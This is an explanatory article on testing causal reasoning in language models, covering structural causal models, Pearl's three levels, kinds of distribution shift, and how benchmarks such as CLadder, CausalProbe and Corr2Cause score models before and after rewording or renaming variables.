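# Testing Causal Reasoning in Language Models by Changing Wording and Meaning

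## Causal questions, distribution shift and the purpose of the test

Tests of causal reasoning in language models measure how well the models answer questions about cause and effect. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word from a large body of text. Current models answer many causal questions fluently and correctly, but their scores don't show how they arrived at the answers. To find out, researchers change a causal problem's wording, subject matter or structure in a controlled way, work out the correct answer to the changed problem, and check whether the model gives it.

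Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, asked several language models whether rising temperatures cause the sea level to rise, given that rising temperatures cause the poles to melt and melting poles cause the sea level to rise. A model can reach the correct answer, yes, by joining the two premises, which takes no knowledge of the climate, or by ignoring them and recalling that warming raises the sea level, a fact found in thousands of articles. More questions of this sort wouldn't show which method a model had used, because recall and inference give the same answer whenever the premises are true and familiar. They can give different answers when the premises are strange, for instance when "people walking faster" replaces one link in the chain, a substitution that Zečević and colleagues also tried.

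### Causal models and their graphs

Working out the right answer to an altered problem requires an exact definition of a causal problem. The usual one is the structural causal model, which comes from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines it by four ingredients: a set V of variables that the model explains, a set U of background variables determined outside it, a function for each variable in V, and a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables. Each function has the form v ← f(pa, u), where pa stands for the values of the variable's direct causes (its "parents") and u for its background terms. The arrow means that the values on the right determine the value on the left, not the reverse.

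The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a homely example without any randomness, a gas grill with three equations:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done), and the other variables are 0 or 1. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on its left. The graph holds less information than the equations. It shows that the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, but not that their values are multiplied.

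Larger graphs contain three small patterns over and over, and much of causal reasoning consists in telling them apart.

- A **confounder** is a common cause of two variables. Hot weather raises both ice cream sales and attendance at swimming pools, an example from Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*
- In a **chain**, one variable affects another through a third, the mediator. The knob changes the gas level, and the gas level changes the flame.
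- A **collider** is a common effect of two variables. Gas and igniter both affect the flame.

The patterns produce different correlations in data. Ice cream sales and pool attendance rise and fall together, but if weather is the only thing connecting them, the link disappears among days of equal temperature. The chain behaves the same way. Once the gas level is known, knowing the knob's position doesn't improve a prediction of the flame. A collider behaves the opposite way. The gas level alone doesn't help predict whether anyone pressed the igniter, but someone who sees a grill without a flame and learns that the gas is on can conclude that nobody did.

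### Three levels of question

Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, illustrates with aspirin. "How often do I take an aspirin when I have a headache?" is a question of association, about what occurs together. It is written P(Y | X), the probability of Y among cases where X holds. "If I take an aspirin now, will my headache subside?" is a question of intervention, written P(Y | do(X)). The do-operator means that X is set from outside, so a fixed value replaces the equation for X and every other equation stays the same. In the grill example, pouring in kerosene to get a low flame sets Flame = 1. The gas level stays at 3 if it was 3 before, and the meat comes out rare. "Would my headache have subsided, if I had taken an aspirin?" is a counterfactual, a question about a case whose outcome has already occurred. It is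 written P(Yₓ | x′, y′), the probability of Y had X been x, given that X was x′ and Y was y′.

Questions at the three levels can have very different answers even when the facts are the same. Bareinboim and colleagues work through an example in which a quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a disease. A symptom, hypertension, appears in 95% of the resistant people and in nobody else. Physicians give a drug to 90% of those with the symptom and to 10% of those without it. Among patients who take the drug, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

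Judged only by association, the drug seems excellent, since 74% of the people who took it survived, against 32% of those who did not. But intervention would show that the drug is harmful, because 25% would survive if a health official gave it to everybody, compared with 40% if nobody got it. The two comparisons differ because physicians gave the drug mostly to resistant people, which makes resistance a hidden confounder.

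Now take a patient who did not get the drug and died. Would the drug have saved this patient? The calculation has three steps.

1. **Abduction** infers the hidden facts from what happened. Resistance has a probability of 25% in the population, but resistant people usually get the drug, and most of those who don't get it survive anyway. Among untreated patients who died, only about 2.2% were resistant.
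2. **Intervention** sets the drug to "taken" and leaves the rest of the model as it is.
3. **Prediction** runs the altered model forward. With the drug only resistant patients live, so the answer is about 2.2%.

Someone who skipped the abduction would answer 25%, which is the right answer to a different question. Abduction also makes counterfactuals harder than interventions, because one has to know which chance events stay the same when something else changes. *What is a counterfactual*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, explains this with the roll of a die.

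Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost always leave questions at a higher level undetermined. More observations of who took the drug and who survived would not be enough to show that the drug does harm on average. A causal graph can sometimes make such questions answerable by adding assumptions that the data do not contain.

### What counts as a shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the examples a model learned from, or does well on, and the examples it is tested on. Let x be the text of a problem and y its right answer. A collection of problems has a joint distribution p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) describes how often each text occurs and p(y | x) describes which answer belongs to a given text. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, classify shifts by which of these two factors changes.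 If only p(x) changes, the shift is a covariate shift. If only p(y | x) changes, they call it a label shift. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. If both factors change, the shift is a full shift, and if neither changes, the test is in-distribution.

These causal tests aim for covariate shift. Each problem states its causal structure and any numbers needed for the answer, so the right answer follows from the text and p(y | x) stays the same. The change is in how the answer relates to some cruder feature of the text, s, such as whether the problem mentions two things that people commonly link. When s is present, the answer might be "yes" nine times in ten among familiar problems, but only half the time among altered ones. A procedure that relies on s will then fail on the altered problems, while one that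 uses all of x will be unaffected. However, if a problem leaves part of its causal structure to background knowledge, new wording can also change the right answer, and a lower score then proves nothing about reasoning.

The changes themselves come in three kinds, which the sea-level question can illustrate.

| Shift | Problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rising temperatures cause the poles to melt. Melting poles cause the sea level to rise. Do rising temperatures cause the sea level to rise? | Yes |
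| Syntactic | The sea level rises because the poles melt, and the poles melt because temperatures rise. Is the rise in temperature a cause of the rise in sea level? | Yes |
| Semantic | Quab causes Blaong. Blaong causes Wahrg. Does Quab cause Wahrg? | Yes |
| Structural | Rising temperatures cause the poles to melt. A rising sea level causes the poles to melt. Nothing else connects the three. Do rising temperatures cause the sea level to rise? | No |

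A syntactic shift changes the form but keeps the problem, the meaning of its variables and its answer. A semantic shift changes what the variables refer to but keeps the causal structure. The invented words in the table come from Zečević and colleagues. A structural shift changes the graph, the number of steps or the kind of causal question. Here the chain has become a collider, and recall gives the wrong answer. Renaming variables can be either a syntactic or a semantic shift. When Jin and colleagues replaced A, B, C with Z, Y, X, the change was syntactic because the letters had no meaning. Replacing "temperature" with A would be a semantic change.

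### Where the shift lies

A shift is always relative to something the model has learned, and a model learns in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, it learns to predict words in general text. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers or example reasoning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it makes its own attempts, and a program rewards those that end in a correct answer. The tester can also put solved problems, called in-context examples, in the prompt before the question, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that the model writes before its answer, either because an example or instruction prompts it to or because training has made it do so by default.

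Hupkes and colleagues therefore ask where the shift occurs in each experiment: between pretraining and test, between pretraining and fine-tuning, between fine-tuning and test, or in more than one of these places. If a model has no separate pretraining stage, the shift can occur only between training and test. The location of the shift determines what a result can show. Researchers who fine-tune a model on one set of causal problems and test it on a reworded set can state exactly how the two sets differ. Those who test a commercial model without fine-tuning it cannot make this comparison, because they have only the test data.

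Researchers often assume that test data differ from training data without checking. Hupkes and colleagues, who reviewed 619 experiments from 449 papers, created a category called "assumed shift" for such studies. The share of these studies had been growing, and they were concentrated where researchers tested pretrained models directly, probably because the training collections are huge and often not public.

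Jin and colleagues judged their computer-generated problems safe for testing the models of 2023 because they believed the problems were not in the training data. That was plausible at the time, but they could not inspect the data, and a test that goes online can end up in the training text of later models. Zečević and colleagues suspected, but could not prove, that this had already happened with their questions about causal chains. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, answered all twenty correctly, and an earlier version of their paper had been public before OpenAI trained the model.

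Invented words only partly make a problem new to a model, because a word like "quab" may be new while the sentence frame around it is familiar. It is usually easier to defend the more modest claim that the model does well on one version of a problem and worse on another that differs in a single stated way. This claim doesn't require knowledge of the pretraining data, but it also doesn't justify calling the second version "out of distribution" in the strict sense.

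### Causal parrots and the rival hypotheses

These tests try to settle a dispute that took its present form when Zečević and colleagues proposed that language models are "causal parrots". They use altitude and temperature as an example. A scientist can measure both in many places and infer that altitude affects temperature, while a language model can get the same conclusion from an encyclopedia that already states it. In their view, the measurements offer something like understanding, whereas the encyclopedia article offers only knowledge.

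Zečević and colleagues start from the theorem that observation alone almost never determines the effects of interventions. A model trained on text has only observations, so it should fail at causal questions, yet it sometimes succeeds. Their explanation is that the observations can themselves be statements about causes. They define a *meta* causal model as one whose observable data answer interventional questions about another causal model. For example, text about altitude and temperature can answer such questions about the physical relation between them. They conjecture that a language model gives the right causal answer only when the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training error. They extend this to fine-tuning, which they say only moves the useful correlations into the fine-tuning data.

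Zečević and colleagues call this a conjecture, and regard two of the three things a proof would need as infeasible or nearly so: identifying the meta model behind the training text, and showing that the causal facts are the best answers by the training objective. They could, however, test whether models answer with causal facts. On the twenty chain questions, which used letters for up to ten variables, OpenAI's GPT-3 got 45% right, Luminous from the German company Aleph Alpha 50%, and Meta's OPT 20%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 rose to 100%, but they point out that it is then impossible to tell whether it understood the task or copied the example's steps. Part of the gain for Luminous and OPT came from giving the same answer to every question.

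These models are several generations old, and the evidence was limited even then. Low scores on letter chains show that the models could not reliably infer, but not that they recited whenever they were right. GPT-4's perfect score is hard to explain by recited facts alone, because no encyclopedia records whether A causes C. But plenty of text contains the pattern "A causes B, B causes C, so A causes C", and a model could match that pattern without being able to handle a collider. Reliance on surface regularities, or shortcuts, is therefore a broader and more durable alternative to inference than reciting facts. Shortcuts are features of the text that predict the right answer in one dataset without determining it in general.

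The theorem does not settle the matter either, because it concerns what follows from data without causal assumptions. When a prompt states the graph and the necessary probabilities, the answer follows from them, and whether a given model can compute it is an empirical question.

The opposing hypothesis is that the model has a mechanism, meaning a procedure that computes the answer from the causal structure and the given quantities, whatever the words. The two hypotheses agree about ordinary scores and disagree about behaviour under shift:

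- If the model uses a mechanism, accuracy should hold steady under syntactic and semantic shift. It may decline with longer problems, since errors accumulate. A procedure that gets each step right 98% of the time gets 96% of two-step problems right and 82% of ten-step ones. The decline should follow the number of steps, though, and not the vocabulary.
- If the model uses a surface regularity, accuracy should fall where the change breaks that regularity and stay high where it does not. Where the regularity now points to the wrong answer, accuracy should drop below chance. Jin makes the same prediction for nonsensical stories and stories that defy common sense, where repeating verbal patterns should fail and formal reasoning should still succeed.

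If accuracy falls after a change in wording that preserves the correct answer, that is direct evidence that the wording affected the model's answers, although the model might have misread an odd sentence and reasoned well from there. Steady accuracy is weaker evidence, because it rules out only reliance on the patterns that the change disrupted. A theorem does link robustness to having a causal model, but under conditions far stricter than a handful of rewordings. A model may also compute some answers and guess others.

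Measuring the fall properly requires attention to how common each answer is. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Many researchers therefore report F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall R (the share of true "yes" cases that it finds) as 2PR/(P + R). In the test of Jin and colleagues, the model must judge whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations, and only about 15% of the claims do. Answering "no" every time gives an accuracy of 84.77% and an F1 of zero. GPT-4 had a lower accuracy, 64.60%, but an F1 of 29.08%. A shift in the balance of answers can also change a model's accuracy when its behaviour stays the same. A model that always answered "yes" would score 75% on the chain questions of Zečević and colleagues, but 50% on an altered set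 with equal numbers of each answer.

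## Choosing causal questions whose answers can be computed

Researchers who alter a causal problem must know the right answer to the altered version, which limits the problems worth starting from. They mostly use two kinds of problem sets. In commonsense sets, people write short everyday problems, and the right answer is the one informed readers agree on. In generated sets, a program builds each problem from a causal graph and probabilities, then computes the answer from them.

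### Questions that rest on world knowledge

COPA is a commonsense question set from 2011 that is still used to compare language models. Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)* describes its 1,000 questions, each with a premise and two alternatives, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. *Improving Commonsense Causal Reasoning* (2021) reprints an item in which the premise is that the bananas ripened and the candidate effects are "We squeezed them" and "We ate them". Choosing correctly requires knowing that ripe bananas are good to eat.

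*e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022) collected 21,324 questions of the same form. Annotators received general statements, such as that copper conducts heat well, and wrote a cause and effect that each statement would explain, plus a false alternative close to the true one. In the copper question, Tom holds a copper block in his hand and heats it on a fire, and answerers choose between his fingers feeling burnt at once and the block staying the same. The team also replaced false alternatives that were easy to spot from their wording. After that, language models shown the two alternatives without the premise scored only 54% to 56%. People scored 92% on a sample of 200 questions, and the best model of the time scored about 75%.

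A third set, CRASS, has 274 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about what would have happened if everyday situations had gone differently. *Compressed Causal Reasoning* (2025) treats it as a test of plausibility because it has no explicit causal graph and no variables that a tester could manipulate. Large models now do well on such questions. In *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026), nine large open-weight models averaged 91.6% on CRASS and 81.1% on e-CARE.

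These sets test whether a model has causal knowledge and can apply it to a new sentence. This ability is useful, and people rely on the same kind of knowledge, but the answers depend on the particular things in the story. If Tom holds a "quab" block, nobody can tell whether his fingers will burn, because quab might conduct heat like copper or like wood. Replacing real words with made-up ones would therefore lower a careful human reader's accuracy too.

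Yu and Zhou formalize this requirement. Let a question q consist of a structural causal model M, a query Q and a map that gives each variable in M an English name. Their transformation T replaces the names with placeholders such as X₁ and X₂ and leaves M and Q unchanged. A reasoner R that uses only M and Q receives the same input both times, so R(q) = R(T(q)). If a language model's answer changes, the names must have influenced it. This test works only if the question states enough of M to determine the answer. Questions in COPA, e-CARE and CRASS don't state M, so the reader has to infer it from the names and general knowledge. Yu and Zhou still apply a version of their test to e-CARE and CRASS by replacing the nouns. The equation no longer holds there, because a sound reasoner needs the information in those nouns.

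### How CLadder builds a question

The best-known set of generated questions is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin, Yuen Chen and others released in 2023. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes CLadder's components as a causal graph, a query, a causal engine that computes the answer, and a text template. The generator combines them in five steps.

1. **Graph.** The program takes a small graph, typically with three or four variables that each have two values. The graphs include confounders, chains and colliders.
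2. **Query type.** There are ten types, spread over the three levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. The most important for what follows is the average treatment effect, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0)), which compares everyone receiving X with nobody receiving it.
3. **Probabilities.** The program draws a probability for each variable given its parents, which completes the causal model. The engine then works out the formula for the query and evaluates it.
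4. **Story.** Each variable gets a name, and templates turn the graph, the probabilities and the query into English sentences.
5. **Answer.** The engine's result becomes a "yes" or a "no", depending on whether the question speaks of an increase or a decrease.

The other query types range from the plain probability of an outcome to the natural direct and indirect effects, which divide an effect into the part that bypasses a mediator and the part that runs through it. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, assign three of the ten types to different levels than Yu and Zhou do, so scores by level from different papers are not always comparable.

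*Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues, 2024) reprints a complete counterfactual item. It begins with an instruction to imagine a self-contained world without any unmentioned factors. In this world, people drink coffee if they live near a college or if a confounder is active, and they earn a high salary if they drink coffee or if the confounder is active. One person lives near a college, and the confounder is inactive. The question is whether this person would have a high salary if they drank coffee. Setting coffee to "yes" makes the salary high, so the answer is yes. Beliefs about how coffee affects a career don't change the answer, because the opening instruction excludes them.

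Knowing every part of an item also lets researchers test parts of the reasoning separately. When Gendron and colleagues gave models the correct graph, GPT-4o improved noticeably but GPT-3.5 did not. They concluded that the main difficulty lay in computing each variable from its causes. The drawback of this control is that CLadder's questions, as *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025) points out, are simpler and far more uniform than real causal problems, which often have ambiguous structure and incomplete data. Answers can also be computed without arithmetic on a graph. The correlation test of Jin and colleagues derives its answers from rules about graphs, and anyone can answer a counterfactual about a computer program by running the program again.

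### The results of 2023

CLadder's questions come in three vocabularies. The commonsense stories use variables from the literature on causality, such as smoking and tar deposits. In the anti-commonsense stories, an unrelated concept replaces one variable, which leads to claims such as that ear shape affects tar deposits in the lungs. The nonsense stories use invented words throughout ("zory affects gwet"). Vamosi restates the accuracy that the CLadder team measured for GPT-4 in 2023, in per cent:

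| | Plain question | With CausalCoT |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.03 | 70.40 |
| Association | 63.01 | 83.35 |
| Intervention | 62.82 | 67.47 |
| Counterfactual | 60.55 | 62.05 |
| Commonsense words | 62.27 | 69.25 |
| Anti-commonsense words | 60.47 | 70.12 |
| Nonsense words | 63.09 | 71.58 |

CausalCoT is a prompt that leads the model through the stages of a formal solution, from identifying the graph and the query type to the final calculation. It raised accuracy on association questions by 20 points and on counterfactual questions by only 1.5.

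GPT-4 did slightly better on invented words than on familiar ones, with or without CausalCoT. This is weaker evidence against simple recitation than it seems, because guessing on a yes/no test scores about 50%. A model that solved 24% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 62%, so GPT-4 had little accuracy above chance to lose when the vocabulary changed. Gendron and colleagues had the same problem with deterministic counterfactuals. They found no consistent difference between vocabularies, but most models were not significantly better than guessing.

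Newer results are less open to this objection. Qwen3, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters released in 2025, scored 84.2% in Vamosi's experiment before any debate with a second model. Its accuracy was 85.0% on commonsense, 84.7% on anti-commonsense and 83.1% on nonsense questions. These differences are small, even though its accuracy was high enough to fall much further. However, the prompt had warned the model that answers might go against common sense, and CLadder may have been in its training data.

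CLadder scores apparently do not depend much on familiar words in this comparison between separate groups of questions. But all three groups use the same sentence templates and present numbers in the same way, so a model that had learned a rule of thumb about the numbers would do equally well with any vocabulary.

### An item with opposite raw and causal answers

To detect such a rule of thumb, an item needs numbers for which the rule gives the wrong answer. Suppose motivation (Z) affects whether students take a revision course (X), and both affect whether they pass an exam (Y). Nothing else connects the three. Half the students are motivated, so P(Z=1) = 0.5. Among motivated students, 80% take the course, and among the others, 20% do. The pass rates for 1,000 students are as follows.

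| | Took the course (X=1) | Did not (X=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated (Z=1) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Not motivated (Z=0) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| All students | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |

Does taking the course increase the chance of passing? Within each group, the course lowers the pass rate by ten points. The bottom row, which combines the groups, shows that 60% of those who took the course passed, compared with 40% of those who did not take it. The overall pass rate is higher for those who took the course only because motivated students, who usually pass anyway, make up 80% of them and 20% of those who did not take it.

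The causal answer comes from giving the two groups the same weights on both sides of the comparison, namely their shares of all students. The two calculations differ only in the last factor:

- Raw: P(Y=1 | X=x) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=x, Z=z) P(Z=z | X=x)
- Causal: P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=x, Z=z) P(Z=z)

For x = 1 the raw formula gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60, and for x = 0 it gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.40. The causal formula, which statisticians call adjusting for Z, gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.45 for x = 1 and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55 for x = 0. The difference changes from +0.20 to −0.10, so the right answer is no.

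In a changed version of the item, the course helps. The pass rate is 80% with the course and 70% without it for motivated students, and 30% and 20% for the others. The raw rates become 70% and 30%, and the adjusted rates 55% and 45%. Both comparisons give the answer "yes", which also matches the common belief that revision courses help. Comparing the answers that three procedures give to each version shows what that version can detect.

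| Procedure | Course hurts (right answer: no) | Same numbers, invented words (no) | Course helps (yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall that courses help | Yes | No basis for an answer | Yes |
| Compare the raw rates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adjust for Z | No | No | Yes |

A "yes" in the last column does not show which of the three procedures the model used. Replacing familiar words with invented ones exposes recall but does not affect the raw comparison, which does not depend on the words. Only items whose raw and causal answers differ can distinguish the raw comparison from adjustment.

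A mixed test can even rank the procedures wrongly. Suppose raw and adjusted rates give the same answer on 90% of the items. A model that only compares raw rates then scores 90%, while a model that adjusts correctly but gets 15% of its answers wrong through arithmetic errors scores 85%. On the 10% of items where the answers differ, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 85%, so researchers need to report these items separately. This matters for CLadder because Clarke and colleagues found that comparing the first two stated probabilities answers many of its treatment-effect questions.

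The course item also has a flaw, because a model could correctly answer "no" by comparing 70% with 80% and ignoring everything else. Asking instead what share of students would pass if all of them took the course prevents this, because the answer, 45%, is neither one of the stated numbers nor the difference between two of them.

### Fresh text as a guard against recall

Another way to prevent recall is to keep everyday subject matter but use events that happened after the model's training data end. Chi, Li and colleagues did this with the dataset CausalProbe-2024 in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They distinguish level-1 causal reasoning, which retrieves causal knowledge from the model's parameters and the prompt, from level-2 reasoning, which can also deduce new causal knowledge. They hypothesize that language models can do only level-1 reasoning.

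They downloaded articles that the BBC and the *Guardian* published between 1 January and 29 April 2024. The training data of the four models they tested ended in August 2023 or earlier. GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote questions about causes and effects in the articles, each with a short passage of background. For the easy version it imitated an example from an existing question set. For the hard version it summarised the article, extracted true cause-effect pairs, invented false ones and combined them into multiple-choice questions. Each version has 3,461 questions. The team compared them with COPA, e-CARE and CausalNet, a set of 1,000 scenarios that ChatGPT had generated. Accuracy without special prompting, in per cent, was:

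| | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 75.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| e-CARE | 68.4 | 77.8 | 81.4 | 86.1 |
| CausalNet | 67.3 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 93.3 |
| CausalProbe, easy | 61.6 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
| CausalProbe, hard | 56.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 |

All four models did worst on the new questions, and Chi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the freshness of the text. The comparison can't establish that, because the sets also differ in authors, subject matter and the quality of the false alternatives. Scores also don't simply follow age, since three of the four models did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE. Freshness can't explain the gap of up to about seven points between the easy and hard versions either, because both come from the same articles.

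Faulty questions explain only part of the drop. Three volunteers checked each of 260 hard questions, and the team kept the 232 that at least two of them answered correctly. On these, Claude 3 Opus's score rose from 69.2% to 73.3%, while LLaMA 2's fell slightly. In a trial with 20 of the hard questions, the 17 candidate volunteers averaged 87%, including the weakest, whom the team later dropped. The models therefore did worse than people, but the gap could reflect careful reading as easily as causal inference.

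Chi and colleagues also tried to confirm that the models had not seen the text, using a method called Min-K% Prob. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, based on the idea that unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability. The method averages the log-likelihood of the least probable k% of tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text). A high average suggests that the text was in the training data. Chi and colleagues report the negative of this average and treat a small value as a sign that the text is new, which appears to be backwards. For LLaMA 3, with k = 20, the value was 12.21 on COPA and 7.29 on the easy CausalProbe questions. By the original rule, the new CausalProbe questions are more likely than the older COPA questions to have been in the training data.

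That result does not show that LLaMA 3 was trained on the articles, which were published after its training data was collected. Questions written by a language model may use more predictable words, and Shi and colleagues found that text length also affects how well the method works. The evidence that the questions are new comes from the articles' dates, which rule out training on those exact articles but not on reports of similar events, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge.

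Dates also cannot rule out memorisation once models train on data from after April 2024, but a generator can supply new questions at any time. Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new CLadder questions, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on scored 94.7% on them. It scored between 94.1% and 95.2% on four public CLadder sets, which include the nonsense and anti-commonsense stories. The model therefore probably did not succeed by memorising answers to individual questions, although the same audit found patterns that the generator repeats in every set it produces.

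## Changing the wording and the symbols

Newly generated items protect a test against memorised answers, but they all use the same sentence templates, and a model may do well on those templates but badly on others. A syntactic shift, which changes only the form of the text, tests for this.

### Rewording a problem and checking its answer

Testers paraphrase single sentences, replace the whole template, reorder the premises, or swap one set of arbitrary letters for another. They can make several of these changes to the revision-course problem at once.

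| Version | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Motivation affects whether students take a revision course, and both affect whether they pass. Nothing else links the three. Half the students are motivated. Of these, 80% take the course, and of the others 20% do. Motivated students pass in 70% of cases with the course and 80% without it, the others in 20% and 30%. What share would pass if every student took the course? | 45% |
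| Reworded and reordered | Without a revision course, 30% of unmotivated students and 80% of motivated ones pass. With it, the rates are 20% and 70%. Enrolment is 20% among the unmotivated and 80% among the motivated, who make up half the year. Exam results depend only on motivation and the course, and enrolment only on motivation. If the school enrolled everybody, how many in a hundred would pass? | 45 |
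| Faulty paraphrase | The facts of the original, followed by: What share of the students who take the course pass? | 60% |

The second version still asks for the adjusted rate. The third changes the question, although it looks like a lighter edit. It asks about the students who chose the course, while the original asks about an intervention. A tester who still expected 45% would mark a correct answer to the third version wrong and count it as evidence of shallow reasoning.

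A letter swap has to start from a version already written in letters, because replacing words with letters is a semantic shift. Suppose Z affects X, both affect Y, the probabilities are as above, and the question is P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). Exchanging X and Z everywhere gives a problem in which X affects Z, both affect Y, and the question is P(Y=1 | do(Z=1)). The answer is still 0.45. But textbooks usually call the treatment X and the confounder Z, and a model that has learned to always average over Z would now get 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.75.

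The safest way to reword a problem is to have a program store it in formal notation and print it with a different template. The computed answer still applies if both templates mean the same thing. For claims about causal graphs, a program can also check that the meanings match, because two sentences are equivalent if they are true in exactly the same graphs.

If a language model does the rewriting, people have to check the results. *CausalityCheck* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to produce variants of causal questions about news stories, and ten graduate students checked 10,800 of them. About one in six failed, leaving 8,920. Some variants required harder edits than paraphrasing, so the failure rate for paraphrases alone may be lower.

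Faults in the original questions matter too, because rewording an ambiguous question can lead a careful reader to interpret it differently. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked 50 questions from each of three generated sets for missing information, ambiguity and wrong answers. They found eight faulty questions in CLadder, four in CaLM and none in their own set. Finding none among 50 is still compatible with a fault rate of up to about 6%.

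### How Corr2Cause works

Jin and colleagues ran the best-known paraphrase and renaming tests on Corr2Cause, their test of inferring causation from correlation. Each question asks whether a hypothesis about causes follows from a premise that lists which variables are correlated and which are independent. The variables are letters, so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

The generator starts with the possible causal graphs of two to six variables. It removes graphs with cycles and keeps only one of any group that differ only in labelling, which leaves 6,325. It then uses a rule called d-separation to work out which variables are independent in each graph. Two variables are independent given a set of others if that set blocks every path between them. The rule extends the grill and ice cream examples to longer paths. The set blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain or common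 cause on that path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither the collider nor any of its effects. If no set separates two variables, the generator adds to the premise that they correlate.

The premise also describes the variables as a closed system, which rules out hidden causes. The generator assumes faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independence relations beyond those the graph implies.

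Different graphs can imply the same correlations and independencies. Such graphs are Markov equivalent, and all the graphs that fit a given premise form a Markov equivalence class. Graphs in the same class have direct links between the same variables and share every collider whose two causes have no direct link to each other, but their other arrows may differ in direction. A hypothesis counts as valid only if it is true in every graph of the class.

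| Premise | Graphs that fit | Does it follow that A directly causes C? |
|---|---|---|
| A and C correlate, B and C correlate, A and B are independent | A → C ← B | Yes |
| A and C correlate, B and C correlate, A and B are independent given C | A → C → B, A ← C ← B, A ← C → B | No |

In the second row, A causes C in one of the three graphs. The answer "no" means only that the claim doesn't follow, and it may still be true. This is why "yes" is rare. Only three of the 90 questions with three variables have the answer "yes". All three belong to the collider premise, and their claims are that A directly causes C, that B directly causes C, and that A and B have a common effect.

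For every pair of variables, the generator produces six hypotheses: a direct cause in either direction, an indirect cause in either direction, a common cause and a common effect. A premise with six variables therefore comes with 90 hypotheses. The current version has 207,972 questions, including 205,734 for training and 1,162 for testing. The 2023 experiments used an earlier version about twice as large, in which many questions appeared twice.

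The team seems to have chosen the test items for the larger graphs by sampling individual questions rather than whole graphs. If so, nearly every test premise with five or six variables also appears in the training set with other hypotheses, which makes a high score on the original test items weaker evidence of causal reasoning than it seems.

### Scores before and after rewording

In 2023 Jin and colleagues first tested 17 models that had no training on the task. BART MNLI, a small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, had the best F1 score, 33.38. Random guessing scored 20.38, and GPT-3 Curie scored 26.43 by answering "yes" to every question. GPT-4 scored 29.08, only 2.65 points higher than Curie. Adding two worked examples and an instruction to think step by step raised GPT-3.5 from 21.69 to 25.44, still below the score for always answering "yes".

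The team then fine-tuned 17 models on the training questions, and most did very well. To find out what the models had learned, the researchers changed the test items in two ways without retraining the models. In one version, they paraphrased the hypothesis, for instance from "directly causes" to "directly affects". In the other, they reversed the alphabet, so that A, B, C became Z, Y, X. The table gives F1 for five of the models.

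| Fine-tuned model | Original items | Paraphrased | Letters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.74 | 55.45 | 67.87 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.29 | 55.95 | 31.99 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.92 | 52.24 | 49.47 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.52 | 65.01 | 46.96 |
| BERT-Base | 69.29 | 61.13 | 35.20 |

All 17 models scored lower under both changes. With the letters changed, GPT2-Large scored less than six points above the score from always answering "yes". BERT-Base had the lowest score on the original items, but on the paraphrased ones it beat all four models that had scored above 94 on the originals. The models that scored highest on the original items seem to have relied most on the wording.

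The researchers chose these two changes because some phrases and letters in the data predicted the answer. Fragments such as "a cause for" and "for D but" appeared disproportionately often when the answer was "no". The published scores imply that the answer is "yes" for 32% of the test set's hypotheses about a common effect, but for only 7.5% of those with the template "is a cause for …, but not a direct one". These clues alone could not produce an F1 of 94.74. The classifiers must also have used the premises, but in a way that depended on particular letters and phrases.

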